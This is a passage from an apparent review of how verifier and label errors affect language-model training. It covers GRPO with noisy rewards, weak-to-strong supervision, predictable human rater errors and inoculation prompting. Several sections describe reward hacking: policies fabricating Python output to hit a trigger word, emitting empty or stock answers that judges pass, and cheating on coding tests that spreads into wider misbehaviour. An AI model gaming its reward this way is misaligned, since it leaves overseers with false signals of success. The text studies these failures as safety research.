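| Qwen3-0.6B | Artificial: 20% of wrong answers pass, 30% of right ones fail | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Artificial: 10% of wrong answers pass, 20% of right ones fail | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM: 2% of wrong answers pass, 39% of right ones fail | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM, as above | 52.5% | 59.2% |

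On programming problems, with a reward model that passed 53 percent of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

These gains probably don't come from undoing particular errors. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same two error rates for every question, and GRPO compares each reward with the average for its question. The false-positive rate therefore cancels, and the correction only multiplies the whole signal by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but it doesn't change which answers the training favors. The stronger reward may be why the corrected Llama model scored higher with artificial errors than the 65.7 percent it scored without them.

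Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which cancels the factor of 1/J and leaves only its sign. A simple correction should therefore change nothing unless the verifier is inverted, but in one comparison the run with it reached 72.8 percent and the run without it reached 76.5 percent. This gap is probably due to chance, and it is larger than several of the reported gains. El Mansouri and colleagues reached 79.1 percent in the same setting by also adjusting the scaling step.

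### Wrong answers that the model tends to give

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on a harder kind of error. They started from math problems in which a supposedly wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had replaced each reference answer. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, they found that 16.4 percent of these answers were acceptable. Removing them left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers. They then trained the same model on mixtures of these problems and correct data.

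When half of the reference answers were wrong, the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, even with the true error rates. None of the five modified training methods tested, including this one, consistently improved on ordinary GRPO, and all finished between 3.1 and 7.3 points below a model trained on correct answers.

The verifier's errors in this experiment depend on the question. If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer to that question and rewards one particular wrong answer. Its sensitivity on that question is zero, so its J is zero or negative, even if its average J over all questions is positive. A correction based on the average keeps rewarding the wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* adds that a wrong reference answer affects training in this way only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Zhu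 and Kang's model often did, because the wrong reference answers came from the model itself. When all the reference answers were wrong, it earned an average reward 149 percent higher than on correct data.

The correction also failed on mistakes people had made. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the repaired ones. With the forward correction, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points, and one model did significantly worse than without the correction.

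Better use of the rewards may not solve this problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts. They build a correction from audits, in which someone checks some of the answers for correctness. The correction makes accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely if it outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers was enough to produce both effects.

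### Naming the fault in the prompt

A developer who knows what is wrong with the training data but can't repair it can still describe the fault to the model. Two teams, led by Nevan Wichers and Daniel Tan, published this method in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. If the data contain programs that pass their tests by cheating, the developer leaves the labels unchanged and adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for programs that only need to pass the tests. Because the instruction accounts for the cheating, the model is less likely to learn to cheat in general. The developer removes the instruction when deploying the model.

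Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with training responses all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they trained the model with an instruction that it always speaks Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Wichers and colleagues found in four settings that the method reduced unwanted behavior without much loss of the skills the training was meant to teach. Instructions that elicited the behavior more strongly before training also reduced it more when used during training.

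*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the idea in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Adding one line to the prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, although the models still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks.

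Inoculation prompting therefore limits how far an error spreads but doesn't correct it. It doesn't require error rates or an answer key, but the developer has to understand the error well enough to describe it in the prompt. A developer who makes the same error as the overseer wouldn't know to include it.

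## What a trained model learns from each kind of error

Developers often train on uncorrected labels because they don't know the error rates or don't suspect a pattern. This contradicts the argument's fourth premise, that whoever uses the labels corrects the errors instead of learning them. What a model trained on these labels (the student) learns depends largely on whether it can predict the errors from the items.

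### The dispute over predictable rater errors

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings has to predict these errors too, so a model that learns the ratings perfectly learns a wrong account of what people want. He adds that a powerful AI that perfectly maximized such ratings would be fatal, but that claim also depends on what the AI does with the ratings once it has learned them. Experiments on ordinary classifiers can test the earlier claim, that training on regular errors teaches a model those errors.

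The discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gives an everyday example of a predictable error. One participant spends 95 percent of a day at a theme park standing in line, but the lines make up only about 30 percent of the memory. A model trained to predict ratings given after such visits would learn to undercount the waiting. The other participant asks why slightly inaccurate ratings should be catastrophic. The answer is that small errors everywhere would be tolerable, but human ratings are very inaccurate in some situations. An average error rate would not reveal this.

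*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, contains the best-known objection. The optimist cites an experiment in which image classifiers learned well from labels that were mostly wrong, and asks why biased ratings should cause death rather than a small loss of performance.

### Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues gave each picture of a handwritten digit one correct label and up to 100 randomly chosen labels. At the highest setting, about 10.9 percent of a picture's labels were correct, and each of the nine wrong digits had about 9.9 percent. A model trained on these labels still recognized 91 percent of new digits.

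Random labels favor no particular wrong answer, so they roughly cancel, and a small lead for the right label is enough if there is plenty of data. To reach 90 percent accuracy, the student needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of about 23. The rule that information shrinks with the square of the lead predicts a factor of about 21.

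Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favored one wrong digit for each true digit. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and varied how often the favored wrong digit appeared. The students did about as well as with evenly spread errors until the favored wrong label was almost as common as the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim replied that this result supports it. A classifier learns how often each label goes with each kind of picture, then answers with the most common one. It will be right as long as the right label is the most common, but if a wrong label became more common, accuracy should fall toward zero. Yudkowsky is concerned with cases where the rating people usually give is wrong, and the experiment stopped just before reaching such cases.

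The experiment also left out item-dependent errors, because the chance of each wrong label depended only on the digit, not on the particular picture. Suppose labelers call every seven with a crossbar a one, and a fifth of sevens have a crossbar. Four fifths of the labels on sevens are then right, a far higher share than in the experiment. But every label on a crossed seven is wrong, so a student that can detect the crossbar will learn to call crossed sevens ones. The student can avoid learning the labelers' errors only if the right label is the most common one in every group of items that it can distinguish from the rest.

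### Mistakes that people made

Human mistakes often depend on the item. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) compared human mistakes with artificial ones on tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech. The researchers replaced up to 20 percent of the expert labels, either with artificial errors or with wrong labels that other annotators had given to the same words, and trained a language model on each version.

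When the errors were random or depended only on the true part of speech, the model's accuracy against the expert labels stayed high even at the highest error rates. With human errors, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. Chong and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that human errors correlate with the text, so the model can learn them.

A developer might not notice this decline. With some of the human errors, the model got worse, but its accuracy appeared to rise when the researchers measured it against test labels containing the same kind of error. The model was learning to agree with the annotators, which raised its score even where they were wrong.

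Human errors are also harder to find afterwards. A common method is to look for labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. The random and class-dependent errors stood out on this measure, but the human errors overlapped with correct labels. The overlap is only partial, since the method still found many real errors in other data sets. Even so, it weakens the idea that regular errors are easier to find. A regular error is easy to spot by comparing the labels with gold labels, but harder to detect with a model that has been learning the same regularity.

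### Labels with equal accuracy and different errors

To isolate the effect of error structure, an experimenter can hold accuracy fixed and change only which labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI as part of a study of whether a weak model's labels can train a stronger one. The study was a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Its main measure is the performance gap recovered:

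(student's accuracy − labeler's accuracy) / (accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − labeler's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its labeler, and a score of 1 means the labeler's mistakes did no harm.

In the main experiments, students usually outperformed their labelers, though by less than they would have with correct labels. It is hard to tell from these results how much the students copied their labelers' mistakes, because the two can also make the same mistake when a question is difficult for both. Burns and colleagues therefore also ran tests with errors they designed themselves.

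The first test used science questions and simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. The labeler used some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the labeler exactly. The student was little more accurate than the labeler. On new questions, it agreed with the labeler's answers more often than those answers were right, which is possible only if it shared some of the mistakes. The researchers then replaced the labeler's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random errors to the labeler's own mistakes, the student was about as accurate as the labeler had been without them, because training had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

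The second test used language tasks. The researchers started from correct labels and reversed enough of them to match a weak model's error rate. They chose the labels to reverse in different ways:

- at random
- on the longest or the shortest prompts
- on the items that a strong model was least sure about
- on the items that a strong model got right with the most confidence

The results varied widely even though the labels were equally accurate. Students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training. Students trained on errors in the longest prompts quickly began to reproduce them, since length is an easy feature to learn. Students trained on a weak model's own mistakes fell in between, and often improved at first before learning the mistakes. Stopping training early can therefore help, but the developer needs some correct labels to know when to stop.

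The last test made the labeler's answer as easy to predict as possible by writing it in the prompt, as the opinion of someone asking the question. The students recovered 0.002 of the performance gap, compared with about 0.2 normally. Burns and colleagues had also developed a loss term that encourages the student to make confident predictions. It normally raised the recovered share to about 0.8, but the share reached only 0.046 when the labeler's answer was in the prompt.

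A comment on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* describes a related distinction that the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2015. A video classifier might learn what the videos show, or it might learn what label a person would give them. A classifier of each kind could give different answers for a video of a written offer to pay $100 for the label "apple". In the last test, the students learned to predict the labeler, which was trivially easy.

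It is unclear which of these tests most resembles people supervising a very capable model. In the main experiments, the largest students copied their labelers' mistakes less than smaller ones did, which counts against the idea that better learners always copy more errors. But those labelers were small language models, whose mistakes may be unlike anything in the students' training data. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behavior in detail, which would make human mistakes easier for them to predict.

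### Consistent falsehoods in training text

A language model's training text may contain both right and wrong answers to the same question. To test which a model comes to favor, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors varied at random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

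Krestnikov then compared the probability the model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the wrong solutions the error-generating program could have produced. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution half of this combined probability.

| Parameters in the model | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
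|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favored correct solutions over random errors but not over a consistent false rule. Small models gave some probability to solutions that never appeared in the data, and this measure counts those as wrong, so their low figures don't show a preference for errors. The figures for the false rule are slightly below 50 percent mainly because its solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct ones 49.3 percent.

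Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a similar but larger set of problems, gave correct solutions 54 to 57 percent of the time when the competing errors were random and 49 to 51 percent of the time when they followed a false rule. One would expect an even split if nothing in the data shows which rule is true. The situation resembles a crowd in which each accurate worker is matched by another who always gives the opposite answer.

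The frequency of errors also mattered much more when the errors were consistent. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent. When random errors made up 80 percent of the solutions, the model still preferred the correct solution in 36 percent of comparisons, well above the 20 percent of the data that was correct.

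Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from an earlier version of the paper: that models reject a false rule more strongly the more complicated it is, that correct solutions get less than an even share against a consistent false rule, and that models of every size prefer truth to random errors. The first and third claims relied on comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. If a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half equally among ten wrong ones, the correct solution wins every such comparison by 50 to 5, although the model has no preference for truth. The 86-million-parameter model scored 87.4 percent on this measure. In another test, replacing one false rule with two raised the score from 47 to 79 percent, while the correct solutions' total share stayed at about 48 percent.

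One consistent error is an exception to the main result. It added a fixed number to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. The 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions a 55.6 percent share against this rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. So consistency alone doesn't determine whether a model will resist an error.

A further experiment with the larger models suggests that the predictability of the errors matters. The wrong answers came from the same range as the random errors, but a digit in the problem determined which one appeared. The correct share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. This could mean that the models had moved toward the false answers or had become less sure of the right ones. They still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer the digit selected.

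### Systematic and random errors in medical images

Krestnikov's models were small and learned from artificial mathematics. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) made a similar comparison on medical images, with errors from a real labeler: BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. They trained some students on BiomedCLIP's labels and others on correct labels randomly corrupted at the same nominal error rate. In each case, they added between 10 and 1,000 gold labels.

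They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5. The ranges in the table span the results for different numbers of gold labels.

| Task | Nominal error rate | Student's AUC, random errors | Student's AUC, BiomedCLIP's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer in lymph-node tissue | 27.2% | 0.94–0.96 | 0.84–0.85 |
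| Telling eight kinds of skin lesion apart | 20.5% | 0.78–0.81 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Assigning 15 labels to chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.58–0.60 | 0.62–0.63 |

On the tissue images, students trained on labels with random errors became much better than their labels, while students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels stayed close to its own AUC of 0.84. Larger students also stayed close to that AUC. With at most 50 gold labels, the best AUC for each of six types of student was between 0.841 and 0.865, although the largest had 11 times as many parameters as the smallest.

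Labels with systematic errors can still help when gold labels are scarce. With 10 gold labels for the tissue task, adding 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels raised the student's AUC from 0.58 to 0.85, but with 5,000 gold labels, adding the same 50,000 lowered it from 0.97 to 0.87. Xu and colleagues recommend adding such labels only when a student trained on the gold labels alone does worse than one trained mostly on the labeler's. In 39 of 42 comparisons, this rule correctly predicted whether the extra labels would help.

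For the skin images, the researchers asked BiomedCLIP only whether a lesion looked malignant or benign. They used that answer for all eight diagnoses, so the labels couldn't distinguish one malignant diagnosis from another. The same information is lost when a rater gives two different categories of website the same rating.

BiomedCLIP's labels were similarly crude on the chest X-rays, because it judged only whether an image looked normal or abnormal. They still worked better than labels with random errors because most of the diseases are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a particular disease. Reversing 28.3 percent of the labels at random leaves about 36 of those cases marked positive and adds about 269 false positives, so only 12 percent of the positive labels are right. BiomedCLIP's labels can't separate one disease from another, but they tend to separate sick patients from healthy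 ones, which helps to rank X-rays for most of the diseases. With 100 gold labels, students reached an AUC of 0.80 for edema (fluid in the lungs) using BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.59 using labels with random errors.

This advantage may depend on the amount of data. The students had 5,000 noisy labels for each image category. With enough labels, random errors at a rate of 28.3 percent would average out, but a student given only normal-or-abnormal labels would not learn to tell the diseases apart, however many it had.

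One of the 15 chest labels was "No Finding", which marks an X-ray that shows none of the diseases. The researchers had copied BiomedCLIP's abnormality score to this label too, so sick patients tended to get a higher "No Finding" score than healthy ones. A student trained on 50,000 of these labels and 50 gold ones had an AUC of 0.284 on "No Finding". Reversing the student's ranking would raise this to 1 − 0.284 = 0.716. The labels were inverted for the same reason as those of the examiner who swapped two columns, and a few gold labels would show the inversion.

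Xu and colleagues advise developers to exclude labels with an AUC below 0.5. Excluding "No Finding" discards useful information, but excluding hernia, the other label below the threshold, makes more sense. Hernia's AUC was 0.459, so close to chance that reversing the label would gain little, and only 0.2 percent of the X-rays show a hernia.

### Errors that the student cannot reproduce

Whether an error is predictable depends on the student as well as the labeler. Suppose a marker's only mistake is to fail good essays under 1,000 words. A student that reads whole essays can learn to copy this mistake. Suppose another student sees only a 200-word excerpt from each essay, and excerpts from short and long good essays look alike. If three in ten good essays are short, excerpts from good essays pass 70 percent of the time and excerpts from bad essays never pass. The more common verdict is correct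 for both groups, so the second student can learn to grade correctly despite the error that the first student would copy.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this point for students that learn by linear methods, such as fitting a weighted sum of fixed features. Li and Cai measure error by the average squared difference from the truth. Such a student inherits the part of a labeler's error that its features can represent and filters out the rest. They describe two situations in which the labelers' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the student can represent the largest part of the labelers' error. A developer who ranks labelers by their own accuracy can therefore choose the wrong one.

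Measuring how much of the error a student inherits requires knowing the truth. Li and Cai show this with an example in which each item has three features, u, z and v, each randomly +1 or −1. One labeler always answers 2u + z + v, and the other always answers −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first labeler and −2u + z from the second. The true answer is ½u + v in one possible world and −½u − v in the other.

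Because the features are independent, the average squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients. In the first world, for example, the first labeler is off by 1.5 on u and 1 on z, so its average squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25.

| | Error if the truth is ½u + v | Error if the truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on the first labeler | 4.25 | 8.25 |
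| Second labeler | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on the second labeler | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In the first world, a student trained on the first labeler is worse than that labeler because it can't represent the part of the truth that depends on v, but in the second world it is better because it leaves out part of the labeler's error. The items, the labelers' answers and the trained students are identical in both worlds, so a developer couldn't determine which case applies even with unlimited unlabeled data.

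The best training mixture gives the first labeler a weight of five eighths in one world and three eighths in the other, and the student's error is 2 in either case. A developer who can't tell which world they are in minimizes the worst-case error by weighting the labelers equally, and the error is then 2.25.

Gold labels resolve the uncertainty. The number needed to choose between labelers depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, which is always fewer than the number of labelers, and it doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation. These results don't carry over directly to fine-tuning a large neural network, because such a network doesn't combine the effects of different labels linearly. But they show that neither a labeler's accuracy nor its agreement with others is enough, in general, to predict what a student will learn.

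### Removing the labels that are probably wrong

Developers with gold labels for a related task can exploit the predictability of errors. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to use a weak model's internal activity as it finished answering to predict whether the answer was correct. They trained the network on questions with known answers, applied it to questions from other data sets, and kept only the labels it rated most reliable.

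In one test on multiple-choice questions, a model with 1 billion parameters that was right 43.1 percent of the time labeled examples for a student with 13 billion parameters. Each method used the same number of training examples.

| Student's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen labels from the weak model | 74.7% |
| Labels that the network rated most reliable | 80.9% |
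| Correct labels | 81.2% |

The network could select good labels because the weak model's internal activity differed when its label was wrong. If someone had flipped some of the finished labels at random, that activity would not show which ones. The method is therefore suited to errors that arise within the labeler, which a student is also more likely to copy. The network worked on new data sets with the same type of question, but it was less reliable when the researchers moved it to a different type of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

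## What reinforcement learning does with a wrong reward

A student trained on a fixed set of labels can copy only the errors in that set. In reinforcement learning, the model in training, called the policy, writes the answers that the verifier scores. If a wrong answer earns a reward, the policy will write more answers like it, so an error that affects few answers at the start can affect most of them later. Reinforcement learning is therefore a harder test of the premise that whoever uses an overseer's judgments corrects the errors instead of learning them.

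### How a score changes the policy

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which compares a group of the policy's answers to the same question, or a close variant of it. Each answer in the group has an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each has an advantage of 1.73, and the six that fail each have an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

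### Learning, drifting and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this procedure does when the verifier's error rates depend only on whether the answer is right. The average reward of right answers minus that of wrong answers is then Youden's index, J. Subtracting the group's average lowers both by the same amount, so the difference is still J. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, gives

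average advantage of right answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ

When a policy is right half the time, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 passes 65 percent of its answers, so σ is 0.48. Right answers have an average advantage of 0.52 and wrong ones −0.52. With the inverted judge, whose J is −0.7, right answers average −0.70 and wrong ones 0.70.

Because σ is positive, the sign of J alone determines the direction of training. Let b be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, and η the size of the training steps. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues find that

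rate of change of b = −η × (J / σ) × b²(1 − b)²

Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, b changes only by chance. The last factor makes learning slow when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A policy that never gives a right answer can't improve, because training has none to reinforce.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They ran each program's tests and then flipped some of the results at random. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8 percent.

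| J | Wrong programs that pass | Right programs that fail | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

A verifier with a J of −0.1 is only slightly worse than a coin toss, but training on its verdicts destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The length limit may have caused part of the drop. As a model gets worse, it may write answers that exceed the limit, and the training software gives these a reward of zero even if they were on the way to being right.

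The formula may explain why the two verifiers with a J of 0.3 had different results. The policy was wrong most of the time, so a verifier that never passed wrong programs passed very few programs. This made σ small and J/σ large. Under the formula, J/σ would be larger for the other verifier if the policy were mostly right.

*Rate or Fate?* also predicts that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, provided that J is positive. The experiment doesn't settle this, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. Other results are mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30 percent of questions,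 although J averaged 0.4. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, the theory instead predicts that the policy will settle between its starting accuracy and the extreme, at a point that depends on J.

### Reversing an inverted verifier

A developer can reverse a verifier by giving a reward of 1 to every answer that fails and 0 to every answer that passes. The standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign, so a verifier with a J of −0.1 becomes one with a J of 0.1. An inverted verifier is worse than a coin toss if the developer trusts it, but better than one if the developer knows it is inverted and reverses it. Reversal works however many possible answers a question has, because the verifier only marks a given answer as right or wrong.

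Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested completely inverted rewards, each equal to 1 minus the correct reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, whose answers the model could not have seen before. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards and did not reliably improve with random ones. With inverted rewards, it rapidly collapsed, although these rewards carried the same information as the correct ones.

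Something similar can happen with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading open-ended answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which negating the criteria lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered it much less.

### Rewarding a word instead of the right answer

The J rule assumes that the policy can't influence which of its wrong answers pass. Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when it can. Their task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly. They built errors into the checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. The models started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached roughly 90 percent with an accurate checker.

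The next table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that set a formula on its own line | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10 percent of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
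| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate as with a correct verifier. Random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo ended up much less accurate when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero.

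The verifier that passed near misses caused a plateau because, by about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. All the answers in a group then got the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. "Certainly" caused a plateau too. The policy began its answers with "Certainly!" and mostly went on to do the arithmetic correctly, but the reward no longer gave it a signal to improve.

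With "python", the policy started writing Python-like code instead of just adding the word to an otherwise normal answer. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. After this training, Qwen solved only 4 percent of the questions even with 16 attempts at each. A model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses.

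### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

Egashira and colleagues measured what they call conditional advantage to explain why one word did so much more harm than another. This is the average advantage that answers containing a trigger, such as a word or phrase, would have had under an accurate verifier. It is positive if those answers are right more often than others in their group, and negative if they are right less often. The researchers also measured how often the trigger appeared before training.

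They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these phrases show how the two measures combine.

| Phrase that always passes | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
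| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau even if they were rare at first. They spread because they came with correct working, and once they were in nearly every answer, the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. "Let me verify" tended to come with wrong answers, but it was rare enough that the policy learned to answer correctly without it, so the error hardly mattered. "Reason step by" also came with wrong answers, but it was common enough for training to reinforce it. The phrase came from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt over and over instead of answering.

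Before training, the verifier that rewarded "reason step by" passed every right answer and only about 15 percent of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.85. The verifier that passed half of all wrong answers at random had a J of only 0.5, yet it produced a policy that was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the first verifier. J measured on the original model's answers doesn't predict the outcome here, because training changes which answers the verifier scores. By the end of training, nearly every wrong answer contained the rewarded phrase, and the first verifier's J had fallen close to zero.

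When the verifier passed near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer errors than when it passed both kinds. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Making an error less regular reduced the harm. When wrong answers containing "python" passed 80 percent of the time instead of always, training was much slower than normal but didn't collapse completely. When they passed half the time, the policy never learned to exploit the word and trained almost normally, because right answers were rewarded every time and so earned more on average. This is the reverse of the claim that regular errors are preferable, but that claim is about someone who studies the errors to undo them. Here the policy benefited from their regularity.

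Occasionally using an accurate verifier helped more with plateaus than with collapses. Using one every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required one every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Why failing right answers did less harm

The most extreme verifier in these experiments rejected every answer written in English. At first this meant rejecting nearly all correct answers, yet both models eventually learned the task. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo began inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

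If a verifier errs only by rejecting correct answers, the policy must still answer correctly to earn any reward. It can learn to avoid formats or languages that the verifier rejects, but it gains nothing by giving wrong answers. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the policy can earn reward without solving the problem, and producing those answers may be easier than solving it.

Rejecting right answers can still harm training. If a verifier rejected every answer to questions in some field, no change of style would help, and the policy would learn nothing about that field. Gupta and Joshi also report that, in one case, correcting a rule-based verifier's false rejections raised a policy's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

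The difference suggests a way to repair a verifier with a known trigger. A developer who discovers that a verifier passes any answer containing "python" could make it fail all such answers, including the correct ones. The verifier would still be wrong about those correct answers, but the policy could avoid this error by leaving out the word, without becoming less accurate. Reversing the verdicts repairs an inverted verifier but would make this one worse, because it would reward only wrong answers that don't contain the word.

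### Errors that a policy can trigger

The J rule and the "python" collapse are compatible once we distinguish errors the policy can trigger from errors it can't. A systematic false positive is a wrong answer that passes because of some feature. Gupta and Joshi call it exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Across the studies they surveyed, they find that exploitability matters more than how often the error occurs.

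Many of the clearest examples come from language models used as judges. Some judges pass an answer that consists only of a stock opening or a punctuation mark. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94 percent of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge passed.

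Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment on a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word during training, so it learned as if the verifier were accurate. They also tried rewarding answers whose length fell within a certain range. The policy had difficulty hitting that range reliably, and in most of these runs learning was only delayed. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of eight biases deliberately introduced into AI judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

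Some errors are neither clearly systematic nor clearly random. The wrong reference answers in Zhu and Kang's experiments rewarded a different mistake on each question, so no single habit could earn reward on all of those questions, and accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong reference answers increased.

The evidence for the distinction comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The J formula also has no equivalent for exploitable errors, so nobody can yet calculate from a verifier's errors whether training will collapse. Measuring the verifier once is not enough, because its error rates can change with the answers it receives. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key and rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from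 strong ones, although that test did not involve training.

### Leaky test suites

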